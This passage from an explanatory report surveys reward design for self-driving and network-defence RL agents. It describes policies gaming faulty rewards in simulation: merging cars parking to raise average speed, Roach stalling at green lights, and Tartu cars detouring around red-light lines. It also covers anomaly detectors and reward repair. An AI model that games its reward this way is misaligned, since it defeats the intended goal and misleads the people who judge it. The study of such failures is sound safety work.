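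Knox and colleagues suggest choosing such numbers by expressing every outcome in money. To use made-up figures, if a kilometre of travel were worth $1 to the passenger and an average crash cost everyone involved $50,000, C would be 50,000. Governments already price some outcomes that are hard to value. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, which it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. Other outcomes, such as a frightened passenger, are harder to price.

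### Would a large penalty stop the car from moving?

One objection is that such a large penalty would teach the car never to move. Early in training, the car crashes constantly. If it crashes every 2 km and C is 100, it earns 2 points and loses 100 each time, so staying parked is the best it can do. Once it stays parked, it gets no practice, so it never improves.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves. With C at 1, the same car gains a point every 2 km, so it is rewarded for continuing to drive. Once it can drive 50 km between crashes, the designers could raise C to 25, and keep raising it until it reached its true value. The low penalties would then be temporary shaping. A penalty that stayed at a level suited to a beginner would be far too lenient for a competent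 driver.

This answers the objection in principle, but they left testing it to future work. The last stages could also be slow, because a simulator has to run for a very long time to distinguish a car that crashes every 50,000 km from one that crashes every 100,000 km.

*DriveMind* (2025) provides some evidence for the objection in its descriptions of existing rewards that it used for comparison. Policies trained on a reward that penalised collisions and gave nothing for progress tended to drive at close to zero speed. This is weak support, because standing still was the best policy under that reward, whatever the size of the penalty. Another reward, meant to encourage smooth driving, often made policies overly cautious because its large safety penalties dominated, which is closer to what the objection predicts.

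Reward shaping can also produce a car that doesn't move. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with the reward function from Roach, a popular driving planner that learned in CARLA. This function rewards position and direction as well as speed. When they quadrupled the number of steps averaged in each update, the policy ended up not driving on many routes, where it still collected the rewards for position and direction. Its driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. Keeping collision penalties low therefore does not guarantee that the car will drive.

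### Adjusting a reward until the policy behaves

Knox and colleagues suggest looking for loopholes by calculating the return for a run that contains a bad habit, then for the same run with the habit edited out. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably encourages the habit. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the published papers, only milder ones such as the racing car that kept to the middle of the track. This may be weak evidence of how common loopholes are, since designers tend to fix the worst ones before they publish.

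The checks for missing and redundant outcomes are simpler. If a reward leaves out comfort, the car can brake and swerve roughly without penalty. If a reward penalises both collisions and repair bills, it penalises crash damage to the car twice but injury to a pedestrian only once. Dropping repair bills would remove the penalty for ordinary wear, so the designer has to separate crash repairs from the rest.

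All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at how it drove, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until satisfied. The Nashville team's five versions followed much the same pattern, though that team published the intermediate failures. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, also found that designs relied heavily on experiment and had little theory behind them. They warned that changing a design or its settings could produce a policy that drove very differently.

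Knox and colleagues object to adjusting a reward by trial and error, although engineers improve most things that way. The reward is supposed to state the task, so a designer who changes it to suit the learner is changing the task. There are also practical problems, because designers adjust the weights for one learning algorithm on a particular set of roads, often with short training runs. They then probably train the final policy for longer, which can expose faults in the reward that the short runs did not reveal. If they go on to compare several algorithms, the one they used while adjusting the reward has an unfair advantage.

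Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers adjust a shaping reward that they have kept separate from the true one, or correct the true reward after a policy's behaviour shows that they had misunderstood or misstated the goal. The Nashville team arguably did the latter when it decided to count the fuel burned by the cars behind, because the project had always aimed to save fuel for all the traffic.

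### What the audit covers

These were research rewards, published by early 2021. Of the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely, at least eight trained policies in simulators or a game, and none of the 19 is known to have trained a production car. Wayve's reward trained a real car, but only in a field test. The racing reward shouldn't count as a safety failure, since crashing in a game hurts nobody. Without it, six of eight rewards still give the crash a higher score than the parked car.

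The calculations also depend on estimates. For example, the indifference point for the pedestrian task depends on how long the parked car waits, because the reward function deducts 1 point for each second of waiting. If the car waits 60 seconds instead of the 120 that Knox and colleagues assumed, the indifference point rises from about 1 km per collision to about 3 km, which is still a very low standard.

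The audit supports no conclusions about Waymo or Tesla, because neither has published the numbers the formulas need. The simple comparison of returns also leaves out any safeguards a production system has outside its reward, such as Waymo's validation layer.

### What has changed since 2021

Later reviews found similar designs. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, report that most of the rewards they examined were plain sums or sums with hand-set weights, and that nine publications left out comfort. Their sample includes at least seven of Knox and colleagues' 19 publications, so this evidence is only partly new. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes the weighted sum as typical, and warns that too many terms make a reward harder to tune and can obscure the main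 goal.

Abouelazm and colleagues also point out that if an obstacle blocks the road, penalties for delay can make waiting score worse than hitting the obstacle. For example, the reward for driving among pedestrians deducts 1 point for each second of waiting and 500 points for a collision at almost no speed, so a wait of more than 8 minutes and 20 seconds is penalised more than a gentle collision.

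They recommend replacing weights with a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority. If avoiding collisions ranks above making progress, a trip that ends in a crash can never score higher than staying parked, however long the trip. But if designers applied that ranking strictly to the probability of a collision, staying parked would also score higher than any trip with the slightest risk of one. Designers would need to set a threshold for acceptable risk, as in Nuro's CIMRL.

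Abouelazm and colleagues found only one method for validating rewards, Knox and colleagues' list of checks, and they consider it hard to apply by hand to something as complicated as driving. They suggest automating the work with software that generates dangerous traffic situations. Looking for loopholes is hard to do by hand, but comparing the reward for a crash with the reward for staying parked takes a few lines of arithmetic.

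The way researchers test policies can also hide a shaping problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that used CARLA and lists lane deviation among the most common performance measures, alongside success and collision rates. If both the reward and the test favour the middle of the lane, a car that fails to move over for a cyclist does well on both.

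Results for individual rewards from 2025 and 2026, all from work in simulators, are mixed. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up terms for progress, speed, distance from the lane centre and how the run ends, much as many of the older papers did. Other papers publish enough numbers to repeat the crash-versus-parked comparison.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. A car that crashes and never arrives scores below a parked one, so this reward passes the second check. But its indifference point is four crashes for every three arrivals. Because the run continues after a collision, a car that hits something once on every trip and still arrives earns 0.25 each time, more than a parked car.

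The terminal rewards in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) are 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Ignoring the smaller per-step terms, a car that hits five pedestrians or cyclists for every three arrivals scores the same as one that stays parked. A training method that also limits risk outside the reward could still produce a much safer car.

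In self-play, many simulated cars learn by driving among each other. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) award a car 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches and subtract C(1 + 0.1v) points if it hits another vehicle at v metres per second. They draw C at random between 0 and 1 for each car and give the car that value as an input, so that the simulation contains different kinds of driver. When C is 0.5, a car that crashes at 10 metres per second loses 1 point, so it outscores a parked car if it has reached five waypoints first. At the most cautious setting, where C is 1, it needs only nine. Some reckless drivers are useful in a simulator, but a policy meant for a real car would need a range of penalties that extends much higher.

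Jaeger and colleagues cite the audit and follow half of its advice. Their reward has no terms for position or direction. It gives 100 points over the whole route and reduces them for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point. A car that drives well but crashes halfway therefore earns 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. They kept the collision penalty small so that training would not punish the car for starting to drive, although Knox and colleagues had argued against such leniency.

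The policy nevertheless drove better than its predecessors. It scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, against 22 for Roach, and had about 85 percent fewer collisions with vehicles. A crash halfway through a route loses the remaining 50 points, which is a strong incentive to avoid crashing. So a reward that fails the second check can still train a better driver than existing rewards do, but people can't rely on it to decide whether a car is safe enough to drive at all, and must decide that by other means. Rewarding the share of the route completed also has a smaller problem, which Knox and colleagues had noticed when they considered a similar term. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

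*CRAFT* (2026) addresses two of the older faults. Its collision penalty grows with impact speed. Its reward function penalises driving slower than 2 metres per second only where the car should be moving and the path ahead is clear, so a car stuck behind an obstacle loses nothing under that term by waiting.

Some researchers have started to automate the trial and error of reward design. *LearningFlow* (2025) reports that designing rewards by hand is still the most common practice, and proposes that language models write them instead. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), a model writes the reward code, and each reward is judged by how often the policy trained on it completes its task. This could save a lot of work, but a success rate counts crashing and never setting off as the same failure, so a car that arrives once and crashes 99 times scores higher than one that stays parked.

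## Driving policies that gamed their rewards in simulation

Arithmetic can show that a reward function favours bad driving, but to find out whether a policy will learn to drive that way, researchers have to train policies on the faulty reward and watch them. Pan and colleagues did this with nine deliberately faulty rewards. Jaeger and colleagues found an accidental case when they retrained the older planner Roach. Both teams, and the more recent ones described below, worked only in simulators.

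### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues used four environments: the Flow traffic simulator, a model of a city's COVID-19 restrictions, a model of a diabetic patient who needs insulin, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward and one or more proxies that differed from it in a known way. They trained policies on a proxy and scored them on the true reward. The same comparison is impossible for a production robotaxi because nobody has managed to write down its true objective.

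They sort the faults into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too little. In ontological misspecification, it measures the same idea with a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. In misspecification of scope, it covers too small an area or too short a time. Their example is a city that monitors speeds only on its highways, and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

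| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
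| COVID-19 | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Penalty for jerky movement too small | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces the patient's costs | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

The researchers chose the faults, so five failures in nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. Two of the five also depend on a debatable true reward. In the insulin model, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk further but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because it cost the patient more overall. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would still call it better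 treatment. In the COVID-19 model, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which is a failure only if the public won't accept restrictions while hospitals look quiet.

The traffic failures are harder to explain away.

### The merge in numbers

In the merge described earlier, cars controlled by small networks joined the main road, while those controlled by larger networks parked on the slip road. A small example shows why a reward for average speed favours parking. Suppose 18 cars are on the main road and two controlled cars are on the slip road, all with 1 km to go. If the two merge, all 20 cars drive at 20 metres per second and finish in 50 seconds. If the two stop instead, the other 18 drive at 25 metres per second and finish in 40 seconds. While those 18 are driving, the average speed of all 20 cars is 22.5 metres per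 second.

| | Average speed of all 20 cars | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars merge | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| Both cars stop for ten minutes | 22.5 m/s | At least 96 s |

A stopped car takes only the 20 metres per second it would otherwise have been doing off the sum used to calculate average speed, however long it stands there, but its commute gets longer every second. In this example, stopping raises the average speed as long as the stopped cars make up less than a fifth of all cars. In the simulator, cars on the main road greatly outnumbered those on the slip road.

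Pan and colleagues call the sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. It is a problem for anyone testing a series of ever larger networks, because the results can look fine until the network is large enough for the policy to switch strategy. The researchers varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. The small network they later used as a trustworthy example for this task had a single hidden layer of only four units.

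The true reward also fell when the team let the traffic policy choose its acceleration more finely, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, the team trained a policy on a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement. Both rewards rose at first, but with longer training the proxy reward kept rising and the true reward fell. The table covers only network size, so it lists that proxy as harmless. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy update that raises the return on the training reward and lowers the return on the intended one, which would cover the Riverraid case.

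A developer who checks that a proxy reward rises and falls with the true reward can still miss a bad proxy, because the check covers only the behaviour a policy already shows, and further training changes that behaviour. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy, once when less than 1 percent of training was complete and again at the policy's highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually clearly positive, even where gaming occurred. Among the cases tested, it was negative only for the merge with speed in place of commute time.

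### Looking for policies that behave oddly

Since a proxy can't be used to detect its own faults, Pan and colleagues proposed a benchmark, Polynomaly, for comparing each new policy with a trusted one that people have checked and found acceptable, if not especially good. In the traffic tasks, the new policy drives five runs of 270 steps. Every ten steps, the detector compares the probabilities that the two policies give each possible action in the new policy's current situation. It measures how far apart they are with either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, then takes the average or the range over the run. A large result suggests that something is wrong with the new policy.

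Each percentage below is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

| Task | Policies tested (problematic) | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured too narrowly | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
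| Merge, speed replaces commute | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task. The two averages were nearly useless at detecting the parked cars, which a person watching would spot at once. The samples are also tiny. The 88.1 percent for COVID-19 comes from only 42 pairs, formed from six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, and one author assigned all the labels.

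A deeper problem is that the method measures difference rather than harm, so a policy that merges far more skilfully than a four-unit network will also look unusual. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that if developers add the detector's score to the training objective, the policy will learn to evade it.

Later work has tried to repair the reward as well as detect the fault. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also starts from a reference policy. People compare how that policy behaves with how a policy trained on the proxy behaves, and the method lowers the reward only for steps that the proxy had scored too highly. In the merge example, a person would see that two cars never reach their destination and would presumably object. The approach depends on people spotting the harm in a recording, which is easier when a car is stationary than when it takes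 slightly too many risks.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) applied automated detectors to 15,247 training episodes (single attempts at a task) across 15 simulated environments. Their countermeasures cut the frequency of reward hacking by up to 54.6 percent under controlled conditions. They expect a smaller reduction in practice, partly because false alarms cause problems and policies adapt.

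### Why Roach waited at green lights

Roach's reward is higher the closer the car comes to a desired speed, position and direction, which hand-written rules set at each step. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies trained with this reward sometimes learned to stay stopped at green traffic lights.

The speed term explains most of it. Suppose it gives

1 − |v − v*|/6 points per second,

where v is the car's speed and v* the desired speed, both in metres per second. (Roach's reward trains it to drive at no more than 6 metres per second. The formula and the other numbers here are simplified for illustration.) At a red light the desired speed is 0, so a stationary car earns the full point every second. When the light turns green, the desired speed becomes 6 and the stationary car earns nothing until the light turns red again.

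Traffic lights in CARLA often have long red phases and short green ones. If a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, a car that never moves earns 30 points in each 35-second cycle, or 86 percent of what a perfect driver would earn, with no risk of a collision. Over ten cycles it collects 300 points, while a car early in training that sets off and crashes after a minute collects 60 at most. Driving scores higher only once the car can go more than five minutes without crashing.

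Jaeger and colleagues saw the waiting in a policy that had trained for about 2 million steps. In many runs it disappeared with further training, as the arithmetic would suggest, but a milder habit remained. In one recording, a fully trained policy approached a green light at 4 metres per second, slowed to 3, and sped up to 5 once it had passed. The researchers presume that it slowed to catch the next red light. Under the simplified formula, slowing from 4 to 3 for six seconds loses 1 point. Stopping at a red light for 30 seconds then earns 30 points, against 25 for driving at 5 metres per second for the same time. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of being stopped by more than 20 percentage points, even before counting the lower risk of a crash.

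This is the same failure as the circling bicycle. The car earns reward for each second it spends in a good state, so it can score well without making progress along its route.

Roach also caused collisions by following bad instructions from its route planner, rather than by gaming its reward. The planner chooses the car's lane in advance and changes lanes at fixed points, and a training run ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. If there is traffic in the new lane, the car has to either stop on a fast road and wait or change lanes anyway. Jaeger and colleagues often saw it change lanes and hit another vehicle.

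### Paying only for progress along the route

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the whole sum with one source of positive reward, the percentage of the route that the car completes in each step. For CaRL, the policy they trained on it, the reward is

r = ΔRC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T,

where ΔRC is the progress in that step, each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, and T is the final deduction, which is 1 for a collision or a red light and otherwise 0. Six events end the run. They are a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, failing to stop at a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds.

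On a 1 km route, every 10 metres earns 1 point. A car that is 4 km/h over the speed limit gets a factor of 0.5 and earns half a point for those 10 metres. If a simple forecast also shows it hitting something within a second, another factor of 0.5 reduces this to a quarter of a point. A car on the pavement or in the oncoming lane gets a factor of 0. A stationary car earns no points for a factor to reduce, so a car could have avoided a penalty by braking to a halt. The team prevented this by keeping the factors for discomfort and near collisions in force for 500 steps, or 50 seconds.

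A car that waits at a green light now earns no reward. Because of discounting, a 30-second wait also reduces the present value of all later rewards to about 5 percent of what it would be without the wait.

The new reward gives less guidance, and policies trained on it did worse at first, scoring 21 out of 100 against 34 for Roach's reward when each update averaged 256 steps. With 1,024 steps, the new reward's score rose to 38, while Roach's fell to 2. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps makes updates smoother, so a policy is less likely to move away from a flawed behaviour that earns a fairly high reward.

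CaRL then trained for 300 million steps, nearly a year of simulated driving, with 16,384 steps per update. This took a week on eight GPUs. In the results below, the driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed | Rate of collisions with vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.18 |
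| CaRL | Route-completion reward | 64 | 82% | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 0.43 |
| Roach | Shaped reward | 22 | 77% | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Shaped reward | 7 | 39% | 2.55 |

The lead over Roach is 42 points, but the change of reward directly accounts for only a few of them. Better training settings had already raised Roach's score from 22 to 34 with its own reward. The new reward and larger updates together raised the score to 38. Several further changes, chiefly a wider view of the road that was harder to learn from, then lowered it to 31, and longer training raised it to 64. The new reward's indirect contribution is probably much larger, since Roach's reward had failed with much smaller updates.

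The comparisons with Think2Drive and PDM-Lite also need care. Think2Drive's code is not public, so Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and had to guess some settings. PDM-Lite has information about coming hazards that no real car's sensors could provide.

### Are simpler rewards safer?

CaRL's reward removes some kinds of failure. A route is worth at most 100 points, so the policy cannot raise its total by driving in loops or waiting, and it no longer inherits the mistakes of a rule-based planner. But a simple reward can still be a bad one. Waymo's 2022 research reward had only two terms, and neither rewarded progress.

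Jaeger and colleagues' reward is also more complicated than its formula looks. It has six ways to end a run and five penalty factors, most of which need thresholds. They kept a factor for distance from the lane centre because policies trained without it ignored lanes. They set loose comfort limits and warn that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

A new fault appeared when the team moved to nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Scenes there last 15 seconds whether or not the car has finished its route. A car that had finished could earn no more reward, so a later collision had almost no effect on its total, and policies drove aggressively to make quick progress. The team added a bonus for every step the car survived, totalling 60 points over a full scene, and scaled the rest of the reward down to 40. A car that covers half its route and crashes halfway through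 the scene gets about 50 points, less than the 60 for one that stays parked. The bonus therefore corrected a second fault, because in CARLA the same crash scores higher than staying parked.

The best result on nuPlan came from returning to a weighted-sum reward that copied the benchmark's own weights. The policy trained with it scored 93.9 in recorded traffic, against 91.3 with the simpler reward, although it also had twice as much training. In early experiments, the same kind of reward made driving in CARLA worse, because a stationary car gets full marks for comfort, speed and distance from a collision. On nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so it can't avoid driving.

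CaRL's most common remaining failures are missing motorway exits and, in some test scenarios, being hit from behind by a car that runs a red light. Neither looks like gaming. CaRL probably misses the exits because the team had stopped showing it the planned route outside junctions, so that it could choose its own lane.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests the effect of a simpler reward more directly. It compares policies trained through self-play on two rewards. One covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the other added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. After up to 100 billion steps, policies trained with either reward seldom caused collisions when the same policy drove the other cars. Both did worse when a standard model of human driving controlled the other cars.

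### Driving around a red light in Tartu

The clearest recent case of a driving policy gaming its reward comes from the University of Tartu in Estonia, where Sisask et al. trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu. They hope to eventually run one in a real car in the city. Their method is based on Gigaflow, an earlier self-play project that reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

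One driving simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across only the lane that enters the junction. A car that crosses the line while it is red loses up to 1 point. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane, going around the line and driving through the junction on red.

The reward only slightly discourages driving the wrong way. If the software compares the car's direction with that of its proper lane, the penalty is at most about 0.025 points per 0.1-second step. In two seconds on the wrong side, the car then loses up to roughly 0.5 points, half the penalty for crossing the line, and it reaches its next waypoints sooner than if it had waited.

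Sisask et al. inspected 110 red-light violations by their better policy on CARLA routes and estimate that 16 percent were of this kind. In the other 84 percent, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which their training allowed but CARLA penalises. Someone who saw only the number of violations would have greatly overestimated the gaming.

Whether the flaw lies in the reward or in the simulated world is partly a matter of taste. *AI Finds A Way* calls the boundary fuzzy because the two together define the task. Sisask et al. propose fixing the flaw by changing the reward to include a further penalty for running a red light at a junction.

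They were puzzled that Gigaflow had almost no red-light violations, although as far as they could tell it modelled lights in nearly the same way. Gigaflow's network was also about ten times as large, and the pattern in Pan and colleagues' experiments suggests that a larger network might find the gap more readily. The projects also differed in maps and amount of training, so the comparison doesn't refute that pattern, but it is a reason not to treat it as a law.

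The policy also ignored stop lines, which its reward did not cover. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the far more common give-way signs, so the team chose not to penalise crossing either. In 63 test scenes where a car on a side road met one on the main road, no cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59 percent of the time. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority, which works only if everyone else on the road has learned the same habits. The policy also stopped for only 39 percent of pedestrians waiting at a crossing.

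### Staying close to human driving

Some of these omissions are hard to fix with another penalty. Sisask et al. have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way properly at a line, and they suggest adding human data. Other teams have begun to do so. *SPACeR* (2025) takes part of its reward from a large model of human driving. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes SPICED, which penalises a self-play policy for departing from one trained on a small set of human recordings.

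This discourages strange manoeuvres such as the Tartu detour, but recordings contain human mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues dropped the penalties for running red lights and stop signs on nuPlan partly because the recordings regularly showed drivers running them. Some of these violations were real, and others came from errors in the map labels.

Developers usually train vision-language driving models, which combine camera images with a language model's general knowledge, by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. The reward for *DriveStack-VLA* (2026) depends on whether a planned path avoids collisions, keeps a safety margin and stays on the road, with a separate term for correctly formatted output. None of these terms rewards progress, so a plan to stand still could often earn the maximum reward. A penalty for straying too far from the imitation model discourages this. If developers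 weakened that penalty to let the policy improve further, they would also increase the incentive to stand still.

In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for loopholes in a reward before using it. The team, from the carmaker Li Auto and two universities, trained a vision-language model on a Waymo benchmark in which people had rated up to three possible paths for each scene. A planned path scores well if it stays close to a highly rated one. The benchmark checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan that swerved into the next lane at 4 seconds and returned by 5 could still get the full score. It also scores each plan against whichever rated path gives the highest result, so a policy could learn to aim for the easiest highly rated path in each training scene.

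For training, the team checked the position at every second from 1 to 5. They also replaced the maximum with an average over the rated paths, weighted by the human ratings, which the policy can't influence. They present both changes as ways to close loopholes in advance, rather than as fixes for gaming they had observed.

Their results still show how far a reward can rise without a matching improvement in driving. They trained on 338 driving sequences and held back 100. Their model's score on Waymo's standard measure rose by 0.5 points on the held-back sequences and by 1.3 on all 438. Curious-VLA, one of the models they trained for comparison, gained only 0.15 points on the held-back sequences but 1.3 on the full set. Most of that model's improvement therefore came from learning what scored well in particular training scenes.

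Driving benchmarks can have the opposite fault to the rewards in Knox and colleagues' audit, and score a parked car generously. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) gives the formula for the score used in NAVSIM, a popular benchmark based on real driving data:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

NC stands for avoiding collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort, each between 0 and 1. A parked car makes no progress but can get full marks for everything else, which gives it 7/12, or 58 percent. If a collision sets the score to 0, a car that otherwise drives perfectly outscores the parked one on average unless it crashes in more than 42 percent of scenes. In the second version of the score, extra terms for comfort and lane keeping raise the parked car's score to 11/16, or 69 percent, and lower the break-even crash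 rate to 31 percent. That rate is still far too high for a policy that trains on the score and has to decide whether to set off.

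## Network defence agents: from simulators to test networks

Researchers have used reinforcement learning agents to defend simulated networks, purpose-built test networks and, in a short trial, a military drone system. None of these agents was protecting a network in everyday use. For *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) reviewed thousands of publications and interviewed 23 experts from government, industry and academia, and found no operational systems as of June 2023. A British military research programme has since moved some agents out of simulators, but only for demonstrations and trials.

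### What a defence agent sees and does

CAGE Challenge 4 is a public competition from 2024, supported by defence researchers from the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It runs in a cyber gym called CybORG, where five agents share the defence of a simulated military network (Dudman and Bull, 2025, *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*). Four agents each protect a group of up to 16 machines, and the fifth protects three such groups at a headquarters. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that no agent defends.

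An agent can't see which machines the attacker controls. It receives two kinds of alert for each machine in its own part of the network, one for a malicious process and one for a malicious connection. Some alerts are false, and some attacks don't trigger any. It also receives the current phase of the military mission, because different parts of the network matter more in different phases.

| Action | Time steps | Effect |
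|---|---|---|
| Analyse | 2 | Collects more evidence of malware on one machine |
| Remove | 3 | Tries to delete the attacker's processes, files and services |
| Restore | 5 | Returns the machine to a known good state, at a significant cost to availability |
| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a fake service that raises an alert if the attacker touches it |
| Block traffic | 1 | Isolates a zone of the network, including from legitimate users |

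An agent can do only one thing at a time, so a wrong action wastes time as well as disrupting people's work. Suppose that 10 machines on a network of 1,000 are infected, and that the detection software flags 90 percent of infected machines and 2 percent of clean ones. It will flag 9 infected machines and about 20 clean ones. If the agent restores them all immediately, it spends 5 steps on each and wipes about 20 clean machines. If it analyses each flagged machine first and restores only the infected ones, it spends about 3.6 steps per machine on average. But the analysis gives the attacker two more steps on every infected machine, which may be enough to reach another.

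Waiting can do just as much damage. Lohn and colleagues describe HermeticWiper, malware that Russia used against Ukrainian organisations just before the 2022 invasion. It disabled computers by deleting software they needed to start up. Engineers had analysed it within hours, but the attackers were already inside the networks, and it was still disabling computers at least a month later. Most uses of AI in network defence have focused on detecting attacks, leaving people to choose the response. Reinforcement learning is meant to automate that choice.

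### Six British projects

Through the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, the UK Ministry of Defence tried to find out whether network defence agents could work on military equipment. Its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded the programme. According to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, the consultancy Frazer-Nash was responsible for the agents, while QinetiQ, a defence technology company, and a partner supplied the test environments and evaluated them. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) puts the funding for its side of the programme at more than £20 million, across more than 100 tasks.

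In 2024 the programme's researchers summarised six of their most mature reinforcement learning projects. The first compared an agent with a rule-based defender, whose rules were written with the help of a security expert with more than ten years' experience. In PrimAITE, the programme's own simulator, both defended a small network against an attack that tried to overload the network. The agent earned a higher average reward than the rule-based defender in about half of the cases, and it always beat a defender that acted randomly.

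The researchers count this as an example of a learned agent outperforming rules, but the agent won only half the time, which is closer to a draw. The measure may also have favoured the agent, which, unlike the expert's rules, was trained to earn reward. The evidence that the agent was easier to adapt is better. When the designers improved the available defensive actions, the agent soon performed almost perfectly, whereas rewriting the rules would have taken too much work. The agent also coped with an accidental error in the network's configuration that the rules had missed.

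The second project, Co-Decyber, used agents to defend a convoy of military lorries in which driverless vehicles followed a crewed one. The agents could choose from about thirty actions and were rewarded when vehicles and cargo arrived. They did better than agents acting at random, which is a weak baseline.

The third project defended a simulated ship's control system, including its propulsion and chilled water. Agents could contain an infection, remove it or restore equipment. A single agent rarely won, but two agents working together often did. Without instructions, they divided the work so that one mostly contained infections while the other mostly removed them. They won more than 95 percent of the time even when they received only three quarters of the alerts, and they could still learn a successful defence when each action had only a 50 percent chance of working.

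Such results may depend as much on the simulators as on the training method. Frazer-Nash reports that GPT-4, a language model with no reinforcement learning for the task, won 90 percent of the time in the ship simulator and every time in PrimAITE.

The fourth project, a "first aid" agent called VIRA, is the one that defended against a real attack. The fifth trained attackers and defenders against each other on networks that GPT-4 had designed and security specialists had checked. It used 60 networks for training and 20 for testing. Defenders trained on 20 networks did better on unfamiliar ones than those trained on one or five. But the defenders had access to the full layout of the network they were protecting, which a real defender may not have.

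The last project, Odin, trained an attacker so that defenders could train against a less predictable opponent than a script. At first the attacker got stuck repeating the same action, and the researchers fixed this by gradually reducing how much each round of training changed its policy. It then learned to find and take over a chosen machine on a ten-machine network.

### The "real" attack on a "real" network

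The programme's researchers claim that VIRA defended a "real" network against a "real" attack at machine speed (the quotation marks are theirs). The trial used a physical test network set up for the experiment, with internet-connected sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops. The agent's actions took effect on this equipment.

VIRA is meant for sites without a security specialist. It reads alerts from detection software and takes containment measures or recommends them to whoever is there, to gain time for a proper repair. The company behind it, Exalens, trained it in a simplified model that translates the alerts and machines of different networks into one fixed set of categories. This keeps training manageable and should make it easier to move the agent to another network.

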